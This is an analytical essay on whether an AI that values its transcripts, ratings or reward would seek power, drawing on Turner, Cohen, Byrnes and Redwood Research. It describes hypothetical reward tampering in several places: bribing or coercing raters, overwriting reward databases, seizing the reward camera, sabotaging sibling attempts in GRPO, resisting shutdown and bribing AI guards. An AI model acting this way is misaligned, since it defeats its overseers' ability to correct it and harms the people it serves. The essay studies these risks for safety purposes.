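# Whether Caring About Transcripts, Ratings or Reward Signals Is a Goal Over World States

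## The claim that a score or a text is part of the world

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by scoring what they write. This training could conceivably produce a system that cares only about its scores or the text it writes. People who work on AI safety disagree over how dangerous such a system would be. Some expect it to lack the usual reasons to seek power, because it would want nothing from the world outside its own conversations. Others answer that texts and scores are also part of the world. They are stored on machines, and people help to produce them, so a system that wanted them would have reasons to gain control of those machines and people.

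### From an answer to a stored number

Suppose a user asks a model how to treat a burn, and the model writes some advice. The advice exists as a pattern of charges in a server's memory. A copy goes to an office, where a rater, whose job is to judge answers, reads it on a screen and presses a thumbs-up button. Software turns the press into a number, called the reward, and stores it in a database. Later, a training program reads the reward and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numerical settings that determine how it responds) to make similar answers more likely.

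Many real pipelines add a step between the raters and the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the common practice, in which people choose between pairs of samples, developers fit a neural network to predict those choices, and the network produces the reward. The grader is then a program that imitates raters and runs on another machine.

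Every part of this chain is a concrete part of the world. The transcript is the recorded text of one run, and it often includes the user's replies and the output of any tools as well as the model's own words. The chain also includes a human rater, a button, some software, a database and a reward register, which is the physical place that stores or transmits the number. Somebody could alter any of these without improving the advice about burns. For example, someone could bribe the rater, or an intruder could overwrite the database row. Researchers call this tampering, which means changing the process that produces or records a score, or the information it relies on, instead of doing the scored task well.

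### Instrumental convergence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, discusses the usual candidates, which include staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and information. Staying in operation is a candidate because a machine that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips. Tarsney thinks many, if not all, of the candidates are forms of power.

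His formal version makes it easy to see why people usually state the claim for goals about outcomes. An agent faces a decision tree. Some branches are its own choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in one of a finite set of final outcomes. The agent's final goals are a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome *o* a number. A strategy *s* fixes the probability of reaching each outcome, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility:

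EU(*s*) = Σ P(*o* | *s*) · *u*(*o*), summing over all outcomes *o*.

In this sum, a step along the way is worth only what it adds to the chance of a good ending. Some steps, such as getting money or access to a server, raise the chances of many different endings.

The stored number can enter the formula as a utility *u* that is 1 if the register ends up holding a high number and 0 if it doesn't. If a careful answer gets a high number with probability 0.8, and adding write access to the database raises that to 0.99, then access is worth 0.19 to the agent, before subtracting any downsides or risks. The calculation would have the same form for an agent that wanted paperclips and could use the same access to make them. If the agent instead values only the act of writing a careful answer on this occasion, it gets the full value by writing one, and write access adds nothing.

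An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement: that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a stronger claim, that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He finds that the leading arguments, including theorems that count how many reward functions favour keeping options open, fail to establish the catastrophic claim.

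The dispute about scores and texts is mainly about reasons, so only the mildest of these claims matters for now. But unlike Thorstad in the bank example, a system that cared only about its score would have no attachment to fairness or law to weigh against the gain. Only the resources required, the risk or an easier route to the same score would hold it back. A system that cared about its score among many other things would be more like Thorstad.

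### The hopeful argument

One version of the hope concerns models that only predict text. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* compares these models with an agent that must make thousands of moves in a game before it receives any reward. That agent has to learn a policy that consists almost entirely of intermediate steps. A predictor that is graded straight after each prediction takes no intermediate steps in the outside world and has no apparent incentive to become good at them. According to *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the values (in a loose sense) of a highly capable model of this kind "do not extend beyond actions-in-contexts", meaning that they concern only which output to give in which context.

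For systems that care about scores, the hope rests more on how little they would want. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses systems that are mainly motivated to perform well in training and evaluation. A reward-seeker, in the usual sense, wants high reward for its current episode, the set of actions that share one reward. People can often give such a system nearly everything it wants while giving up very little. It does not care about the rewards of other episodes, and many fitness-seeking systems would be indifferent to events years away.

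With the premises written out, the hopeful argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The system's only final goal concerns its transcript or its score.
2. A system has reason to influence a thing only if that thing makes a difference to what the system finally cares about.
3. What happens in the wider world makes no difference to the transcript or the score.
4. So the system has no reason to influence the wider world.

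Premise 3 is the weak one because it is not true in general. Even for the advice about burns, bribing the rater or flooding the data centre would change the score. The argument works only for a system built to make the premise true.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* attempts this with a theoretical design, BoMAI, that selects actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. A human operator is in a room, and BoMAI can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, which ends the episode. By then the episode's rewards have already been given, so BoMAI can't raise them by affecting the outside world and gains nothing by trying. The paper treats the hijacking of reward as the default failure of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its hopeful conclusion about BoMAI depends on the room and the timing. The argument doesn't rule out BoMAI influencing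 the operator, who is inside the room.

### The reply

Critics of the hopeful argument point to the physical things that produce and record a rating. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue about a claim by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical powerful system whose goal is high ratings. If its idea of "ratings" refers to the raters in a building, the obvious plan is to lock them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. If the idea refers to the place where software records the press, the plan is to take over the software and fill the database. One speaker reasons that a system that cares how its outputs look to a particular observer would do best to seize the observer's sensors and then control everything else that might affect them. The speaker isn't sure this is right, and says it feels more like the expected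 answer than like something obviously true.

The general form of the reply has five steps.

1. Transcripts, raters and reward registers are physical things.
2. So a preference about a transcript, a rating or a reward is a goal over world states.
3. A goal over world states gives an agent reasons to gain influence over whatever affects those states.
4. People, machines and institutions in the wider world affect transcripts, raters and registers.
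5. So the system has reasons to gain influence over those people, machines and institutions.

### Two senses of "goal over world states"

The problem is that steps 2 and 3 need different meanings of "goal over world states." Step 2 is safe only if the meaning is broad, and step 3 is plausible only if it is narrow.

In the broad sense, a *world-state goal* is any preference about how the physical world is at any time. Step 2 hardly needs defending under this definition, because a transcript or a rating has to exist somewhere in the physical world.

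In the narrow sense, called an *outcome goal* from here on, the preference is about what the agent's action causes to be true afterward. Means-end reasoning requires a goal in this sense, because an agent has a use for influence when it could help bring about some later state of affairs.

Many world-state goals are not outcome goals. Suppose a woman wants not to lie in her next sentence. Her preference is about something physical, the sounds that leave her mouth. She satisfies it completely by speaking truthfully, and money or power would not help her. Her neighbour wants there to be fewer lies in the world, which is an outcome goal. Money and power could help him achieve it, and so might telling a lie himself.

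A model that wanted only to produce, now, the word that fits its context would resemble the woman. Producing the word is a physical event on a chip, so the model has a world-state goal in the broad sense. If step 3 covered all such goals, it would imply that this model has a reason to gain influence over its surroundings, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. If step 3 covers only outcome goals, it doesn't apply to this model, and showing that words and scores are physical is not enough for step 2.

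A preference about scores can often be an outcome goal. The rater reads the answer after the model has written it, and the score is recorded later still, partly as an effect of what the model wrote. A preference for a high recorded score is therefore an outcome goal, and it gives the model at least some reason to influence the record. In a transcript, the model's next word is its own act, but the user's reply and the results of tool calls come afterwards and are partly caused by that act. A preference about the whole transcript can therefore be an outcome goal even when a preference about the next word is not.

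Marklund and colleagues make much the same distinction in different terms. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. In their example of a coding agent, the outcome is a sequence of future observations, such as new prompts and the logs from software tests. Text can therefore count as an outcome if the agent will receive it. Their reward function depends only on the outcome, so two identical logs get the same reward even if one comes from working code and the other from an agent that rewrote the tests. Under conditions they state formally, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective of this kind tends to bring about catastrophe, while random or very simple behaviour stays safe.

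### What remains in dispute

The example of the woman who wants not to lie suggests that a preference about something physical doesn't by itself create an incentive to seek influence. The obvious additional requirement is that the object of the preference come after the act and depend on it. Even that may not be enough to create an interest in the wider world. BoMAI has an outcome goal, since its rewards follow its actions, but it is designed to have nothing to gain outside the room.

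A system's capability and how easily it is satisfied also seem to matter. Redwood Research holds that systems which chase good evaluations are easy to satisfy, but that very capable ones would probably disempower people anyway. These claims are compatible because, at some level of ability, taking over becomes the most reliable way to get even something modest. If both are true, caring about scores is neither inherently harmless nor necessarily as dangerous as wanting to remake the world.

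The argument so far concerns what a system would have reason to do if it cared about its transcript, ratings or reward. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* distinguishes the two. On the dialogue's reading, Yudkowsky claims that an AI which optimised hard enough for the ratings people assign would leave those people dead. One can accept that claim and still doubt that training on ratings would produce an AI with that aim. Observations of current models gaming their tests bear mainly on the question of what training produces.

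The use of reward in training doesn't settle the matter either. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which may have been about something other than reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses reinforce the habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up, and the robot may come to care about clean floors without caring about the button. Turner has since acknowledged that language models could be a harder case, because they can learn the idea of reward from their training text before any scoring starts.

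## Final states, observations and actions as the objects of a preference

Two agents with outcome goals can care about different parts of what follows their actions. Suppose a model answers a user's questions about a burn, and software then stores one score for the whole conversation. The model might care only about the score stored at the end. It might instead care about everything it received, which includes each of the user's replies, in order, and then the score. Or it might care about all of that and also about what it wrote.

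An agent can have preferences over final states, observation histories or action-observation histories. A final state is how things stand at the end. An observation history lists everything the agent sees from start to finish, and an action-observation history also lists everything it does. Alex Turner proved that, under certain assumptions, most preferences over observation histories strongly favour keeping one's options open, while preferences over action-observation histories don't favour it at all. His proofs respond to an older worry that a preference over histories can fit any behaviour.

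### A utility function for every behaviour

People often use coherence arguments to defend the idea that a capable AI would maximise expected utility. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the conclusion is roughly that, whatever you care about, you do best to assign consistent numbers to those things and maximise the expected sum. Yudkowsky's illustration is a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. The customer can keep doing this, losing money without ever getting a better pizza.

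Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that repeatedly paying to swap pizzas is foolish only if the customer cares which pizza ends up on the table. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen is paying a little money for entertainment.

In 2018 Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that an excuse of this kind is always available. Take any agent and write down its policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

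U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

U assigns 1 to every step at which the agent does what it was going to do anyway. Any other policy scores less, so the agent counts as a perfect maximiser of U. A robot that twitches at random, or a model that answers every question with the same word, also perfectly maximises a utility function built this way. So if all we know is that a system maximises some utility function over histories, we can't predict anything about what it will do, including whether it will seek power.

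The twitching robot doesn't use U to choose its movements. An outside observer made up the function to fit them. A system that cares about its score, in the sense that matters here, uses that preference to choose between plans. This requirement rules out many of Shah's examples, but not all of them, because a planner could also have odd preferences about histories.

Yudkowsky has replied that training would remove the odd ones. An environment that grades later results would penalise an agent for wasting energy on running in circles, even if the agent could in principle love running in circles. Another participant in that discussion thought this was a reasonable prediction about training but that it added a premise. The argument for danger needs some reason to think that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and only then can it move from outcomes to power. He gave the example of a play stock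 market in a school, where the pupils don't care about finishing rich but badly want the ticker to show their favourite funny numbers. They would leave obvious profits lying around. (Someone answered that those pupils would soon run out of pretend money, and that more sensible traders would then set the prices.)

If we suppose that a system wants a high recorded score, we have the missing premise, because the score is recorded after the act. But the pupils also have an outcome goal, which is about a number on a display, and it doesn't make them want money.

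### Future states and other preferences

Byrnes divides preferences into those over future states and all others. An agent with preferences over future states compares plans by how the world would be after each plan ends or, in the central case, long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens during the plan.

Byrnes uses the distinction to think about corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could disempower everybody now and hand power back much later. If it wants humans to *remain* in control, that plan is bad, because the preference covers the whole period and not only the end. Byrnes thinks an AI could combine this kind of preference with an ordinary one about, say, the number of paperclips. He also expects powerful future systems to have some preferences about the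 distant future, and criticises people who think we could do without such preferences.

One commenter objected to the division, arguing that a preference over trajectories, or whole courses of events, still concerns consequences in the physical world. The commenter added that Turner had found that such preferences lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. This objection is close to the reply that transcripts and scores are physical things. Byrnes answered that he had meant "trajectories" as broadly as possible. For example, a rule against turning left now can be written as a preference that ranks all trajectories in which the agent turns left now as tied for last and all others as tied for first. He later reworded his post to avoid the word "trajectories".

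I think the two were mostly talking about different objects. Turner's strong result concerns trajectories of observations, which come to the agent from outside, while the rule about turning left concerns the agent's own act. An agent can follow that rule fully even if it has no influence over what happens next.

A second commenter objected to the division because states contain records. If a logbook records every event as it happens, a preference about the past is equivalent to a preference about what the book contains in the far future. Byrnes considered two extreme cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will, and it will look like an ordinary goal-seeker. If nobody can ever alter the book, a preference about its contents is in effect a preference about history, and the agent will look much less like a goal-seeker. Real transcripts and reward registers are closer to the hackable book,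 since anyone with the right access can edit them. The commenter thought the world as a whole was closer to the unalterable book, because it is full of records and no one could secretly falsify all of them consistently.

The most general version of this objection comes from physics. The basic laws are reversible, so a complete description of every particle at midnight on 1 January 2050 would fix everything that had happened before. Any ranking of histories up to that midnight therefore corresponds to a ranking of states at that midnight. Byrnes accepts this but considers it an irrelevant technicality. An agent that wants to tell the truth right now can be redescribed as having an extremely complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms decades later, but it still behaves like someone who wants to tell the truth right now.

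His answer seems right. If world states are described in enough physical detail, even the wish to be truthful in the next sentence is a goal over later world states, so having such a goal can't be what gives an agent a reason to seek influence. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to seek influence partly because it cares about almost nothing except paperclips, so many different routes would satisfy its preference. Turner's results make this more exact.

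### Turner's three cases

Turner counts the possibilities that each choice leaves open. In his example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning that its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays in control.

With a four-pixel image, death leaves the agent one possible observation history, while staying in control leaves it 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29), because each of the 49 remaining steps offers four choices and each choice produces a different picture. For any utility function over observation histories, almost every way of shuffling its values among the histories puts the highest value on one that requires staying alive. For the larger image in his main example, Turner compared the chance of getting a utility function that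 favours death with the chance of picking the same atom twice at random from the whole universe. Picking the same atom twice is about 10^117 times more likely.

The effect is much weaker for final states. A dead agent ends with one picture, while a living agent can end with any of the 16 patterns that four pixels can form. There is still a tendency to favour survival, but the ratio is 16 to 1 instead of 10^29 to 1.

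The effect vanishes for action-observation histories. In Turner's set-up, a dead agent keeps choosing a pixel at every step, although its choices no longer change the picture. The history includes those choices, so exactly as many histories are possible if the agent dies as if it lives. For every utility function that favours staying alive, you can swap the values of the two branches and get one that favours death. Turner concluded that the best behaviour for a typical preference of this kind would look like random twitching. He proved this for deterministic environments and said, without proof, that he expected nothing interesting in stochastic ones.

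A commenter recalled an experiment in which something similar seems to happen. Somebody gave a chess engine an evaluation function that assigned random numbers to positions, and had it play against itself at different search depths. The versions that looked further ahead still consistently beat the others. They tended to make moves that gave their pieces more mobility, apparently because the highest random number was more likely to lie in a branch with many positions.

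### A count small enough to do by hand

Suppose a machine has a screen and three buttons, which turn the screen red, green and blue respectively. An agent first chooses between two options and then has two more steps. Option A cuts the wire connecting the buttons to the screen, so the screen stays grey whatever the agent presses. Option B leaves the wire alone.

An agent that cares about observation histories can get one history under A (grey, grey) and 3 × 3 = 9 under B. If we assign ten different values to these ten histories at random, each is equally likely to get the highest, so the best history is under B in 9/10 of the assignments.

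If the agent cares only about the final colour, A offers one result (grey) and B offers three (red, green or blue), so B includes the best result in 3/4 of the assignments.

If the agent cares about action-observation histories, its preference depends on the buttons it presses as well as the colours it sees. Under A, the screen stays grey, but the agent can press the dead buttons in 3 × 3 = 9 sequences. A and B therefore allow 9 histories each, so B contains the best history in only half of the assignments.

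This even split depends on the agent being able to keep pressing after it chooses A. The following derivation is new, but it applies Turner's method to a case his post leaves out. Suppose A switches off the agent as well as the screen. A then leads to only one action-observation history, in which the agent chooses A and does nothing afterwards, while B still leads to nine. The count is again 1 against 9, and the best history follows B in 9/10 of the assignments. With *k* available actions and *n* steps left, the fraction is *k*^*n* / (*k*^*n* + 1), which is close to 1 for any sizeable *k* or *n*.

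| What the preference ranges over | Open under A | Open under B | Share of random assignments in which B holds the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| Final states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Action-observation histories, agent keeps acting under A | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |
| Action-observation histories, A also stops the agent (new derivation) | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |

So a preference that includes the agent's own actions removes the incentive to stay in operation only in a model where nothing can stop the agent from acting.

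Several people came close to this point in discussing the earlier posts. One of them, who had helped write an earlier paper that uses the same construction as Shah's, noticed a problem with the construction. If the policy calls for an action that ends the run, an agent that maximised U could do better by skipping that action, losing 1 now and gaining 1 at each of the extra steps. He fixed this by giving the agent nothing for the rest of the run once it departs from the policy.

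In another exchange, one participant proposed a utility function for a robot that wants to twitch, in which a twitch at step *t* is worth 1/3^*t*. A twitch now is worth twice as much as all possible later twitches combined, so the robot always twitches now and never makes preparations. A critic objected that if something jammed the robot for a while, it would do whatever let it start twitching again soonest, and might take control of a repair drone. The first participant replied that in the standard mathematical model an agent is never unable to take one of its actions. The critic answered that the model is an abstraction and that people can interfere with real agents.

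Turner had a similar argument with someone who imagined adding a small device to the environment that logs all of the agent's actions. Every state would then contain the complete action history, the counts would be equal, and instrumental convergence would seem to disappear. Turner agreed that it does disappear for arbitrary preferences over states that include the log. But he pointed out that the device is peculiar because, by assumption, it keeps logging the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. With a security camera, a dead agent can't affect the footage, so the normal reasons to avoid death apply.

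### Transcripts of words, replies and scores

A transcript is more like the camera footage. When someone stops the process that runs a language model, no more words appear.

A model's actions are the words it writes, and it could have an arbitrary preference about their sequence in one run. If it annoys the user or breaks a tool, it can still write every text it could have written before, so counting the available texts gives it no general reason to keep the user happy or the tool working. Stopping the run early does reduce the number of texts available. With two words left and a vocabulary of 50,000, stopping leaves one text, the unfinished one, and continuing leaves 2.5 billion. Most preferences of this kind would therefore favour letting the run continue to its end. They would be indifferent to what happens after the run and to anything outside it that can't interrupt the writing. A predictor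 that cares only about its next word would have no reason to keep the run going after that word.

Now add a user who replies. Suppose that under option A the user walks away and sends nothing more, though the model can keep writing into the empty chat. Under option B the user stays for two more exchanges, and each of three possible messages would get a different reply. What the model has reason to do depends on which parts of the transcript it cares about:

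- If it cares about the whole transcript, its own messages and the replies, the count is 9 against 9. The replies add no new possibilities, because in this simple case the model's messages already determine them.
- If it cares only about the replies, the count is 1 against 9. Most such preferences favour keeping the user in the conversation.
- If it cares only about a final score, and the user who stays could leave any of three scores while the user who walks away leaves a blank, the count is 1 against 3.

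By these counts, a transcript is no more dangerous to care about just because it contains other people's words. The incentive to keep the user around appears when the preference depends only on the user's replies and not on what the model writes. Real users are less predictable than these counts assume, and once chance is involved, the equal count for whole transcripts no longer follows from Turner's proof.

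Language models also read their own earlier words as input, which makes their actions hard to separate from their observations. Turner notes that you can turn any preference over action-observation histories into one over observation histories by including the agent's last action in its next observation. A model's context already does this. Whether we call the words actions or observations shouldn't matter, because the name doesn't change how many different transcripts each option leaves open.

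A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that it might be more natural to focus on preferences about things clearly external to the process that picks the actions than on preferences about the distant future. By that standard, a user's reply or a stored score is external even if it arrives only a second later. Turner similarly contrasts preferences over future observations with approval-directed agents, which focus on selecting the right action.

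### Why a preference for high ratings is no random draw

In May 2023 Turner added a warning at the top of his post. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct but now thought the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it had confused reward with utility. In his view, reward functions are not goals, real systems do not follow optimal policies, and reward in training usually serves to update the network.

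These are good reasons not to infer a trained system's behaviour from the reward function its developers chose. They matter less when we suppose that a system wants high ratings and ask what it would then have reason to do. Turner has since said that the theorems do tell us something interesting about the utility functions an agent uses internally to plan. The point about optimal policies still holds, because a real planner may overlook its best option or fail to carry it out.

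Another problem is that the fractions 9/10 and 3/4 apply to utility functions whose values are assigned at random. Supposing a preference for high ratings makes this problem worse, because we then know in advance that higher ratings get more value.

Suppose a conversation can end with a low, middling or high rating. Option A ends it and locks in a rating, while option B continues it and keeps all three ratings possible. If A would lock in a high rating, nothing under B can beat it, so an agent that wants a high rating has no reason to choose B, even though B leaves more possibilities open. If A would lock in a low rating, the agent should always choose B. The 3/4 figure is wrong in both cases because it is an average over many imaginary agents, including some that prefer middling ratings and some that prefer low ones.

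One participant in the discussion of Turner's post tried to defend the count by giving more weight to simple preferences, on the theory that a real agent's preference is likely to be simple. He argued that for each utility function that doesn't favour power, *N* others do, each only slightly more complicated. A critic replied that picking out one of those *N* functions takes about log₂ *N* extra bits of description. Each extra bit halves the probability, so each function becomes *N* times less likely and the advantage cancels out. The critic also pointed out that the description would have to include a model of the environment, which could be long. The participant withdrew the claim. So a large number of power-favouring preferences doesn't automatically mean a large probability of getting one. Simple preferences could still be unsafe, though, and a preference for high ratings is about as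 simple as a preference can be.

Philosophers who have examined the theorems have similar reservations. Thorstad mainly criticizes the 2021 model by Turner and colleagues. Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may tell us only a limited amount about how actual agents will behave. He expects it to predict more where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

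The machine with the coloured screen suggests why that should be so. Suppose B also gave the agent a grey button. Then B could produce every final colour that A could, plus three more. Leaving aside any downside to pressing buttons, B would be at least as good as A for every preference over final colours, and showing this would not require imagining a random draw. Complete control of a rating register would be similar, because an agent that could write any rating could satisfy a preference for high ratings, low ratings or prime-numbered ratings.

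Most opportunities are more limited and have drawbacks. For those, we have to calculate expected utility as usual, asking how likely a high rating is under each option and what the agent would risk by trying to improve the odds. The answer depends on what the agent means by a rating. Flattering a rater may raise the rater's opinion as well as the stored number, while overwriting the database raises only the number.

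## Which physical thing a preference for high ratings picks out

Suppose a model has written its advice about the burn and the rater has given it a thumbs-up. A system that wants high ratings could want several things. It might want the advice to be good, since that is what a thumbs-up is supposed to indicate. It might want the rater to believe the advice is good, or it might only want the rater to press the button. Pressing the button leads to a stored number, a number used in the training update, and a copy in a log that developers read, and the system might want any of these to be high.

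Good advice usually produces all six. When somebody interferes or makes a mistake, some occur without the others, and then it matters which one the system's preference is for.

| What "a high rating" means | What would satisfy the preference | What the system has reason to influence |
|---|---|---|
| The quality that the rating reports | The advice really helps people with burns | The work |
| The rater's sincere judgement | The rater believes the advice is good | The rater's beliefs, by good work or by deception |
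| The act of rating | The rater presses thumbs-up, for any reason at all | The rater's conduct, including by bribes and threats |
| The stored number | The database holds a high value | The rater or the database |
| The number used in the training update | The training program calculates with a high value | The rater, the database or the training program |
| The copy in a log | The log shows a high value | Anything that feeds the log, or the log file itself |

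Interfering at one point in this chain changes what comes later but nothing earlier. Wrong but convincing advice gets the rater's sincere approval, and with it the button press and all three numbers, but it doesn't help anyone's burn. A bribed rater presses the button without thinking any better of the advice. An intruder who overwrites the database row before the training program reads it can get a high number into the training update even though the rater pressed thumbs-down, while one who edits the log changes only the log.

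The later the rating comes in the chain, the more ways there are to get it. A system whose goal is a high stored number could write good advice, flatter the rater, pay the rater or break into the database. If it has no way into the database, it may still write good advice, because that may be the easiest method.

The number used in the update often differs from the stored one. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts get 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the best attempt is 0.3 ahead. If that attempt could sabotage the other three and reduce their rewards to 0, the average would fall to 0.225 and its lead would grow to 0.675, although its stored reward would still be 0.9. (GRPO also rescales the lead, which changes these figures but not the direction.)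 Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay, lists systems that want their reward to be high relative to other attempts. These systems have a reason for sabotage that a system interested only in its own stored number would lack.

A preference could also be about the system's own inputs. Theorists often study agents that receive their reward as an input, like images from a camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau, in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to alter its own observations. They argued, without complete proofs, that a reward-driven agent would use the box because it would then observe a reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it would average otherwise. They expected agents that pursue a goal or try to predict their inputs to use the box too, but they expected that agents that seek knowledge would not use it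 consistently.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would reach a similar conclusion by its own reasoning. Cohen explained the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter gave a shorter version in an article in The Decoder.

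Their example assumes the designers have a magic box whose screen shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The number is always right, so gullible raters and badly chosen targets aren't a concern. The agent is a program on a computer, so the designers point a camera at the screen, software reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers don't give the agent a description of how the world works, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise the reward.

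After a while the agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. Every past reward fits both models, because nothing has come between the box and the camera. Other candidates lie further along, such as the number that the digit-reading software sends down the wire.

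The agent can test the distal model against the proximal model by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so it rejects the distal model. No experiment can favour the box over the camera, because all the agent's evidence about reward comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a general inability to tell a message from what the message refers to. The agent may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

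From then on the agent tries to keep a high number in front of the camera. It also has reason to guard against anything that might block or damage the camera, including people who want to switch it off.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and will pay for information that is worth having.
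3. It does not start out vastly more confident in the distal model than in the proximal one.
4. Testing the models costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Suppose an agent deciding whether to run the paper test averages a reward of 0.6 from honest work, expects to act a million more times, and gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. If the proximal model is right, controlling the camera would raise the average to 1. The expected gain from finding out is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 units of reward, while the agent would lose at most one unit by running a one-step test. Cohen gives an example at the other extreme, in which an agent cares only about its next five rewards and thinks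 one model is a billion times more likely than the other. That agent could gain at most about five billionths of a unit, so it shouldn't run the test.

Cohen thinks a chess program would probably not meet the assumption about initial confidence. The idea that reward comes from winning at chess is much simpler than the idea that it comes from a computer on Earth that simulates the board and might register a win that never happened. The program would also find it hard to test the more complicated idea by moving pawns. But an agent that must understand cameras, computers and people to do its job already has most of what it needs to represent the proximal model. A language model that has read about data centres and raters seems closer to this agent than to the chess program.

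### Objections and Cohen's answers

An interviewer suggested doing the paper trick a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button that the designers press. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to take seriously. He said he would like people to look into this.

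The other interviewer asked why the agent would stop at the camera. If it can build defences against comets, it can surely edit its own code and set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum. Cohen answered that the edit isn't enough, because if people notice it and shut the machine down the next day, the agent loses all its later rewards, whichever model is right. Editing the cell and then guarding the computer could be a good plan. So if the preference picks out something deeper inside the machine, what the agent has to guard changes, but an agent that cares about rewards far into the future still has a reason to guard it. Cohen agrees that the argument should fail for an agent that cares only about the next few rewards.

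Cohen expects other AI systems acting as guards to have the same weakness if they are of the same general design. A more advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for not raising a fuss, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. A guard that wanted to thwart the other agent would refuse, but he thinks such a stand-off would be unstable because a single mistake by either side could decide it.

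Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it is a more basic challenge, because it casts doubt on the idea that a trained agent tries to find out what its reward depends on. In reply, Cohen suggested dropping the word "reward" and thinking about an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must work out what counts as success in each game, and it can only learn this from something it observes, such as the score. Any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal can play the same role. If a chatbot treats the words "perfect, that's great" as its sign of success, it could try to control what its microphone picks up.

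Turner's essay limits its argument to a family of training methods that don't plan with a model of the world. A commenter in *When is reward ever the optimization target* answers that these methods can still produce a network that runs its own planning algorithm, and that this algorithm may aim at reward.

The interviewers also brought up evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making most of them care about it. Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is slow and can test a trait only in real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate new situations like that and train for them in advance.

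Cohen also said that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is certain that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. I think this misses an important difference. If a woman who wants to lose weight discovers that she can turn the dial on her scales back by five kilos, she learns something about her scales but still wants to lose weight. An agent that simply wanted the world to be good would likewise conclude from the paper test that its camera was easy to fool. Only an agent that takes its goal from the incoming reward would change its aim.

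In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner goes further and argues that such an agent would have a reason to leave the reward alone. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button. It would then stop putting rubbish away, so pressing the button is a bad idea by its current standards.

The box and camera example therefore shows how hard it is to give a learning agent a preference for what a rating reports if rewards are its only evidence about what to want. It doesn't show that every such preference will turn into a preference for the rating itself. Language models are somewhat different, because in ordinary training they never receive the reward as an input. The closest equivalent to the paper test is when a model does something that raises the reward without improving the work, and the update strengthens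 whatever produced that behavior.

### Mallen's causal graph

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research drew a graph of this process in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward in each episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that imitates raters. In outline, the main path is:

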